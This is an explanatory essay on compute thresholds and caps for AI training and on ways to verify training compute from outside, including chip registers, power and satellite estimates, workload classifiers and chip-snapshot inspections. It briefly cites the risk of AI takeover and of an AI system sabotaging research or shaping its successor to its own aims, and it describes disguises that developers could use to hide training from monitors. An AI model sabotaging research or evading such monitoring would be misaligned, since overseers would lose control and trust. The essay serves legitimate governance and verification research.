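Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made much of this case before reasoning models existed. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) criticized two trigger thresholds, the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP above which an executive order by President Biden required developers to report. Hooker called such thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Small recent models were already beating much larger older ones, thanks to better data, fine-tuning and other techniques that add little to a compute total. Scaling laws predict loss, but Hooker argued that regulators overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities, let alone which dangers, would appear at a given scale. The relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so a number fixed in law would soon be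 outdated. Hooker preferred thresholds that move with the field and draw on several measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers in AI governance, gave the standard defence the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but argued that it works as an initial filter, because it correlates with capability, developers know it early, and outsiders can check it. They argued that no rival measure could match this combination. A regulator can use compute to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide what the developer must do. They also expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time. Heim returned to the argument in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, written with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), which describes thresholds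 as imperfect but among the best options available for identifying models that may be high-risk.

The two sides largely agreed on the facts. Hooker attacked the use of compute as a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler did not defend that use. Their defence of compute as a filter does not support a fixed cap. A loose correlation between compute and risk is good enough for a filter because a second, better test follows it. A cap has no second test, and Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should not determine which safeguards are appropriate.

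Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker on the technical question, most clearly in the case of reasoning models. Lawmakers have nevertheless kept compute as a filter. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the EU's threshold remains, and some American states combine compute with a company's revenue, roughly the kind of supplement Heim and Koessler recommended.

A fixed threshold used as a filter can end up covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of new models above any fixed threshold will grow faster each year. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would select 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This suits a filter, which should select the leading models, but it would make no sense as a cap because every new record would raise the limit.

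The opposite failure is to miss models that matter, and here the newest evidence comes from Anthropic.

### Two facts from late 2026

ITHome reported a figure from Kaplan that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic had once expected to be well past that mark. In a statement from early 2025, reproduced in Willison (2025), it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Across the field, Epoch AI forecast about 10 to 80 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, depending on the scenario.

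California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP as its threshold for a frontier model. If the state counts compute as Kaplan did, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, although a single model above it is enough to bring Anthropic under the law. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would likewise not have affected most of those models.

The figure covers only models that Anthropic released. Many releases are deliberately small, cheap models, and "most" allows for a few very large ones. The counting rule determines whether the figure includes compute used for teacher models and discarded attempts, and that choice can change a total many times over. Still, the figure shows that a leading company can sell a year's worth of strong models while mostly staying under a limit that looked very high in 2023.

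The other finding comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR had access to training compute figures for many areas of the company's work and to the scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR roughly estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

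METR ruled out only that faster growth in training compute caused the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's compute may well have kept growing, and that growth may account for a good part of its progress, as it did before. But if compute contributed at its old pace while total progress doubled, the contribution from everything else must have more than doubled. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be one very large component of the acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, had already guessed that algorithms accounted for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress.

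If the rate of efficiency improvement doubled, a fixed cap would loosen faster. The yearly gain in the earlier example would rise from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9, since two years' progress would fit into one. After three years, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would permit what had taken 7.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start, rather than 2.7 × 10²⁷.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it would help competitors go faster; ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's complaint that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Infobae reports that METR also warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both caveats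 concern the size of the acceleration, not the finding on compute.

### The ceilings proposed

People who want a hard ceiling have known about the loosening problem for some time, and they deal with it in quite different ways.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, has proposed the lowest ceiling. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they declared them in advance. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, would be allowed because its training used a little over half the permitted compute. Post-training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ FLOP. Large models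 already in service could stay in use, and the post-training limit is meant to stop anyone from making them much stronger.

A technical body set up under the treaty could change these numbers, and the draft would also prohibit research that makes AI training more efficient. This ban is drastic, but it is consistent with a study by Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, that found caps alone do little to stop such research. It would also make verification much harder, because people can come up with better algorithms without a data centre.

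Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, proposed a ceiling a thousand times higher in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP per model and the speed of a trained model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed limit partly addresses reasoning at the time of use, which a limit on training compute ignores, although a developer could try to divide one large system into several that each stay below the limit. Both ceilings would hold until governments agreed internationally to lift them.

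If efficiency tripled each year, as in the earlier example, the thousandfold gap between MIRI's ceiling and Aguirre's would equal a little over six years of algorithmic progress. If research continued unchecked, a run at MIRI's ceiling in the early 2030s could match one that Aguirre's would have allowed in 2025. The rule on algorithms therefore matters as much as the FLOP limit.

AI 2040's *Plan A*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland, Larsen and Dean belong, proposes that the United States and China agree to pause software progress just before AI could begin to improve itself rapidly, while letting the stock of computing hardware grow very large. Effective compute would then rise through added hardware while algorithmic efficiency stayed fixed. The extra hardware could help researchers make AI safer, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with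 dry tinder* objects that it would still be there if the deal collapsed. A company released from the pause with ten times the chips could run ten times the experiments, and all the algorithmic progress that the pause had held back would come in a rush. A ceiling on hardware would reduce that risk, but it would also give up whatever the additional compute would have done for safety research.

### Capping the share of compute that goes to research

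If the danger comes from how companies use their whole stock of chips, a rule could address that use directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute between uses and then shift compute away from capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability also counts.

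Their illustrative company looks like this before and after the shift:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

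The top two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", the runaway phase in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by one year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they think governments should use it to put a more durable regime in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

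Unlike a per-run cap, a cap on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research covers small experiments as well as big runs, so dividing one run into five or swapping pretraining for RL doesn't avoid it. But this cap can loosen too. If the company's stock of chips grew by a factor of 4.4, it could do as much capabilities research with 15% of the new total as it once did with 66% of the old. Better algorithms and AI assistants would also let it do more with each chip. Lifland and colleagues, whose version of the rule sets a minimum share for customers, suggest that the government regularly measure the capabilities of the newest models and adjust the shares if progress is too fast. Nobody can take compute back out of a finished model, but a company can move chips from one use to another within weeks, so a percentage is easy to revise.

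To make the shares checkable, each company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip, who started the job, and which model and data it involved. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. Every two weeks, it might publish the result, an error estimate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as not advancing capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. An independent auditor would check the disclosure.

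The sorting is the weak point. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that many cases are unclear. A company could describe a capabilities project as safety research, or run experiments on rented chips that never appear in its own logs. They consider the basic version of the audit too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then.

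Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the cap. If the error is a share of the company's whole compute, a firm that reports using the permitted 15% on capabilities could be using 21%, two fifths more than the rule allows. That would be a serious overrun, but still less than a third of the 66% in the example without pacing. An audit with this error could show that a company had slowed down considerably, but couldn't settle a dispute over one or two percentage points.

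The main alternative to a cap on the share is a delay before a company may use its newest models for AI research. Under the nine-month version suggested by Lifland and colleagues, a model that finished training in January could not help to build its successors until October. Besides slowing research, they argue, a delay postpones the point at which an AI system could sabotage the research or shape the next model to suit its own aims. According to ITHome, Kaplan also favours a waiting period in his December post, before a frontier model is used to develop the next one.

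A delay lets a company's staff keep all their chips and run as many experiments as they like with older models, while a cap on the share lets them use their newest model but takes away most of the chips. If METR is right that most of the recent acceleration comes from AI doing research, a delay targets the cause more directly, but it would do less to slow progress that comes from very large experiments. Larsen and Dean argue that auditors could verify either rule from the same logs, which in their design would record which model was running inside the company and which research jobs it launched. To enforce a delay, an auditor would look for a new model's name in those records. This is simpler than judging the purpose of every job, though someone would still have to decide when a programmer's question to the model counts as AI research.

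## Checking compute from outside the developer

Compute thresholds rely on developers' own reports, so a government that doubts the figure from a company or a rival country needs evidence the developer does not control. Large training runs leave such evidence because someone has to buy the chips, house them, wire them together, and supply power and cooling. An outsider can estimate a site's computing capacity from it, but establishing what the site was used for is much harder.

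### Chip sales and ownership registers

An outside count of specialised chips can begin with sales, since a handful of firms sell most of them. Epoch AI estimates that running all the chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. Sales figures give a world total but do not show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group tracks large data centres, estimates that the group's database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

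A register would record the owner and location of every chip. Shavit wants the countries that produce chips to monitor the supply chain, so that nobody can acquire chips secretly and then declare too few to inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Inspectors would visit the declared locations, perhaps aided by cameras and hard-to-fake identification marks. Owners of small quantities could be exempt.

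A new chip register would initially be missing many chips that had already been sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Inspectors could probably trace many of the chips sold before monitoring began, but not all of them. Shavit notes that these unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that a verifier can reliably detect, since a smaller run might fit on them. Old chips matter less as new ones get faster, but better algorithms make old chips more useful.

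Even a complete register would show only who has the chips. Two companies with 10,000 chips each would look the same in it even if one used them to train a single large model and the other used them to forecast the weather.

### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. These providers charge by the chip and the hour, so they already know how much compute each customer used. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes proposals for providers to keep records for regulators, verify what customers do and in some cases enforce the rules.

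A rental record shows the most compute a customer could have got from the rented chips. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can get at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But a customer with four such rentals from four providers could just reach the threshold by running the chips at full speed, and no provider would see more than a quarter of the compute. To catch this, a regulator would have to combine the records by customer, and each provider would have to recognise which rentals were for training.

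Records kept by a separate provider also don't help when a developer owns its data centres. And a provider might be complicit, particularly if its government is. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, and treating a provider's failure to report one it could reasonably have noticed as evidence against it.

### Power, cooling and satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide from the air. Epoch AI's analysts look for three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans, backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building a data centre in Madison County, Mississippi, they found the site by searching satellite images for cleared land and for buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

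Cooling equipment gives an estimate of power, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate capacity from manufacturers' specifications:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the chips and surrounding computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Building permits and air-quality permits for the generators provide a further check.

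Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the group's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

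The method also works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks, because a determined state could build data centres underground or disguise them as other facilities. Images also rarely show who is using a site, and developers often rent capacity under secret contracts.

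### From megawatts to FLOP

Outside groups can estimate a data center's power. Epoch AI, for example, estimated Colossus 2's IT power at 946 megawatts in August 2026, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still gave that figure in early November.

To turn power into chips, an outsider needs the power that each chip takes up. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes a stock-market filing that describes the site's first cluster as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts each with their servers. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 2.18 kilowatts:

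chips = 946 megawatts ÷ 2.18 kilowatts ≈ 435,000

The filing lists at least 440,000 chips in total. Epoch AI based its power figure partly on the same filing, so the close match is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's analysis of the cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts.

A GB200 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds:

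maximum compute = 435,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a verifier estimating the maximum should assume full speed because it doesn't know how efficient the developer is. If the power estimate were off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, that maximum could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10²⁸ to 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The site has also kept growing. Epoch AI put it at 1,246 megawatts by the end of November, with enough chips for about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

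The same arithmetic gives the smallest site that could reach a particular limit in 100 days, again at full speed on GB200s:

| Limit | Chips needed | IT power needed | Time at Colossus 2 (946 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's proposed cap) | 23 | 0.05 MW | 8 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 230 | 0.5 MW | 1¼ hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | 2,300 | 5 MW | 13 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's proposed cap) | 23,000 | 50 MW | 5 days |

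A power estimate can therefore show that a site is too small to have broken a rule. A site with 2 megawatts of these chips, for example, could not have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But Epoch AI's public database, built from satellite images, generally includes only sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, which is 20 times the power a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. It would miss many places where a developer could break a rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP.

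For a large site, the bound shows only what the operator could have done. Colossus 2 could have used all of its 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train one model, or none of it for training. Its owner, SpaceXAI, shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and Epoch AI notes that data centres typically draw an average of only 60% to 80% of their capacity. To find out how much of the total went into training, an outsider has to look more closely at what the chips are doing.

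### How the chips are connected

A site's wiring gives some indication of its purpose. Chips that train a model together must keep combining their updates to the weights, which takes very fast links. A group of chips serving a finished model to customers mostly exchanges text with the outside world. An inspector can count the cables and read the switch specifications without seeing any code.

A rule could go further and limit the speed of the links. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. A connection of 400 gigabytes per second moves that in about a third of a second. At 100 megabytes per second it takes 23 minutes, and 10,000 updates would take more than five months just to transmit. The slower connection could still easily carry customers' questions and the answers.

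Training does not require this much communication, which weakens a link limit. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often and to compress them, and they keep improving these methods. Much of RL also needs less communication than pretraining. A link limit would stop the usual way of training but give developers a strong reason to find another.

Training spread over many sites causes similar trouble for rules based on size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, suggests that inspectors could confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre and exempt it from monitoring if it could not support a large run. But several exempt sites might together carry out a run too large for any one of them. A verifier would have to add up all the chips controlled by the same owner, which again requires a good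 register.

A verifier could record the data moving between chips instead of limiting the links. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that both sides have inspected and that log a random sample of this data. Analysts would compare the sample with the work the operator had declared. The most thorough taps would require changes to hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips, and analysts would need the key to make use of encrypted traffic.

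### Telling training from other work

Training and serving customers both keep chips busy, but they draw power in different patterns. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's effects on electricity networks, describes training as a fairly steady load lasting days or months, with sudden drops to 20% or 25% of full power when many chips sit idle at once. The load from serving customers rises and falls with demand.

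Workload classification uses such differences to identify the kind of work. Researchers record examples of each kind, let software learn the patterns and test it on new recordings. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work, including serving models, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of a kind not included in the examples it had learned from.

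These readings pass through software that the chip's operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them unless the chip prevented it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. In 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered. Weight updates stood out most clearly because the chip briefly draws much less power during them. The researchers also disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the others. This method caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the dip in power raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The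 disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so a single power meter for a whole facility is more attractive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects the rhythm of a large run, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. The method can follow this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data at only two readings a second, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same loss.

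However, all the data-centre power traces in that study were simulated, and each simulated site devoted 90% of its computing power to one job. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that other work with a regular cycle would set off the detector. The result is a good reason to test facility meters at real sites, but a regulator could not yet rely on it.

RL makes training harder to distinguish from serving, because writing attempts is the same kind of computation as answering customers. In the earlier example of a model that trains on one attempt in ten, writing the attempts takes 20 of every 26 FLOP, or more than three quarters of the compute. A classifier that correctly identified every update to the weights could still leave most of the RL compute out of the total, although a rule like the EU's would probably count it.

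Classification also cannot distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. A run that stops just below a cap produces the same signal as one that continues past it, and classification doesn't reveal a run's data or purpose. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it too coarse to verify detailed rules by itself. It could still lower the upper limit on training compute estimated from a site's power. If a verifier knew that only a tenth of Colossus 2's chips had been training over the 100 days, that limit would fall from 1.9 × 10²⁸ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, before any allowance for RL.

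### Accounting for declared work

In another approach, the operator declares what its chips are doing and a verifier checks that nothing else is running. The verifier only needs to detect departures from the declaration, not recognise every form of forbidden training.

The verifier can confirm that the declared work took place by rerunning a random sample of it on trusted chips and comparing the results. It then has to show that this work accounts for nearly all the site's capacity. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much a perfect power meter could help with this.

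Checking declared work against energy use is difficult because the energy per operation varies. On the A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved, while a hidden eight-bit operation could take as little as 0.51. If the declared operations use little energy but the verifier must allow for ones that use more, each leaves up to 1.09 picojoules unexplained, enough for two hidden operations. The hidden work must also fit into the time left over. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42% of the chip's time. Because eight-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast, the other 58% has room for hidden operations equal to 116% of the 16-bit operations the chip could have done in the full time.

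This is an upper limit that a real cheater might not reach. In the team's example, a schedule designed to match the expected energy hid 41%. Giving the verifier extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions, reduced the limit to 5.9% in the strictest case. Even 5.9% of Colossus 2's 16-bit capacity over 100 days would be more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times California's threshold.

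The detailed pattern of a chip's supply current reveals more than its total energy use does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of an H200 while it served a small model or sat idle, then had software flag anything that looked different. Over a day of testing, the software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, usually within about three seconds, though it had been given no examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work alone. At that rate, the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 would produce about 50,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

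The method depends on an honest initial recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the system raised an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When the recording included some training, the system could later miss hidden training and give no sign of a problem. A commercial site also serves many models and replaces them often, and each change might require a new recording.

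Under another proposal, the operator would fill all the memory that the declared model does not use with data chosen by the verifier. The verifier would then ask for random pieces of that data at short notice. A chip that had overwritten the data with a hidden model could not return the requested pieces in time.

### What the surveys say about cost and readiness

The surveys agree that much of this technology is unfinished. Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They regard whistleblower programmes as ready to use and interviews as relatively simple, but cannot say how effective either would be against a state that chooses its staff carefully. A large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4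 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Those numbers will fall if AI takes over more of the research.

Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Existing chips have a poor record of resisting attackers, and replacing them would be expensive. In their example, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is more than three times what Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 cost at 946 megawatts. External sensors avoid that expense, but precise measurement might require making and installing millions of them, one for every chip. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

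Very little money had gone into the problem when they wrote in 2025. They list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant monitoring devices and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. Experiments in 2026 have begun to fill the gap, though mostly on single chips or small groups of them.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion about the technology but stress that governments can often make up for its limits with access. An inspector who can walk through a data centre, count the chips and examine the cables needs less sophisticated equipment than one who must work from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Secrecy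 is usually the main objection to inspections. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack, the survey's lead author, argued that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

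## Reconstructing a run from chip logs and training records

Outside measurements can show that chips are training a model, but to enforce a rule on data, hyperparameters or methods, a verifier has to know what the chips computed. This would also help enforce a compute cap, because the verifier could see how the operator divided a site's total compute between models.

Shavit designed a system for reconstructing each run from two sets of records, one stored on the chips and one kept by the developer. The developer's records are complete but much easier to fake, so the verifier checks them against the chip records, which are sparse but hard to fake. The design leaves several technical problems open, and the hardest is how to test the developer's records without repeating the run.

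### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies those weights to the developer's own storage. The timing is random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could load other weights just beforehand.

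The firmware also computes a hash of each snapshot and stores it in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the code or find a second file that produces the same code. The hash therefore keeps the weights secret but prevents the developer from later substituting different ones.

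The developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the hyperparameters (including the code and random seeds), and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. Developers already save checkpoints so they can resume a run after a failure.

The verifier then picks chips at random from a register of chips and their owners. Inspectors can visit the data centre, or the developer can send the chips to a neutral site. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, which also shows that the developer hasn't secretly sold the chip, read the hashes, and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from an inspector examining it.

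For every hash of model weights the inspectors find, the developer must supply a transcript of a training run that would have produced those weights. This applies to small runs as well, because inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of a model how long the model had been training. If the transcript passes the verifier's tests, the verifier can use it to check any of the rules Shavit considers. The transcript includes the total compute, the share of steps that used RL, and the training data, and the verifier can run benchmarks on the final weights. A developer that refuses to supply a transcript gives the verifier reason to suspect a violation, much as a company does when it refuses an audit.

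Nvidia once used a mechanism similar to this firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. Applying it to AI training is harder because the firmware has to work out which part of the memory holds the weights, and the same chips also run climate models and other programs that have no weights to save. Until someone finds a reliable way to tell these jobs apart, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the system could then guarantee only that no forbidden run took place on the others.

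### How many chips to inspect

A large run leaves snapshots on many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period. It is easier to read in two parts:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

s ≥ (Tₘ / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the forbidden run, and s is the number of chips to inspect per period. The other symbols are inputs, shown with the values for one row of Shavit's table:

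| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Compute of the run to be caught | 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| a | Compute one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (about one H100 at full speed) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |

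The run needs H / a, or about 1.47 million chip-days. Spread over a year, that takes 4,030 chips, or 4% of the developer's stock. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Multiplying 4% by 95% gives q, about 3.8%. An inspector who examined 59 chips would miss every incriminating snapshot about one time in ten. Examining 59 chips over the year means just under five a month, and rounding up to five gives about 60 inspections a year, the figure in Shavit's table.

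The 90% chance in this calculation applies to a run that uses twice the limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It does not apply to a run that only just exceeds the limit, because a snapshot from the first 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP cannot show that the developer continued past that point. To have the same chance of catching any run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator would have to set the limit at half that figure and carry out about 120 inspections a year.

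The number of inspections depends mainly on what share of the chips the run occupies:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 19 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Not possible with this stock | 58 |

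The system thus requires far fewer inspections for high limits than for low ones. By the same formula, enforcing MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on an owner of 100,000 chips would take about 7,600 inspections a year. The number would rise each time a regulator lowered its cap to offset better algorithms.

A developer gains little by changing how many chips the run uses and for how long. Using fewer chips for longer makes each chip harder to find but gives inspectors more rounds to find it. Shavit calculates that this reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, and that using more chips for less time raises it. Several companies could also pool their chips so that each contributes only a small share. To counter this, an international verifier would have to sample from the world's chips as if they had one owner.

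Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take, assuming ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021. The estimate grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity, so a tenfold increase would require more than 2,000 inspectors unless the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also rose.

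### Re-running part of a run

Inspections are useful only if the verifier can tell a true transcript from a false one. The verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the final weights, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much compute as all the developers combined.

An exact match would also be unlikely. Chips round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can vary from one run to the next. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how these differences build up in a small image classifier, ResNet-20. On their scale, a gap of 1 meant the repeated weights were as far from the originals as those of a separately trained model. The gap was 0.001 when they repeated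 one update at a time from the recorded weights, but 0.955 when they repeated the whole run from the beginning, even with the same data in the same order.

Their solution was to restart from the recorded checkpoints, so that rounding differences have little time to grow. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the updates that lead to the next, and accepts the segment if the result is within a set tolerance of what the developer recorded. Saving a checkpoint after each full pass through the data was enough, and many developers do that anyway, so the records added almost no overhead. The largest model in the tests was ResNet-50, with roughly 25 million weights.

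The verifier can also save compute by re-running only some segments. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and 5% of them are false. Re-running 45 at random uses 4.5% of the original compute and has a 90% chance of including at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the same sample has a 4.5% chance of including it. Jia and colleagues therefore re-ran the segments in which the weights changed most, because updates from genuine training tend to be small.

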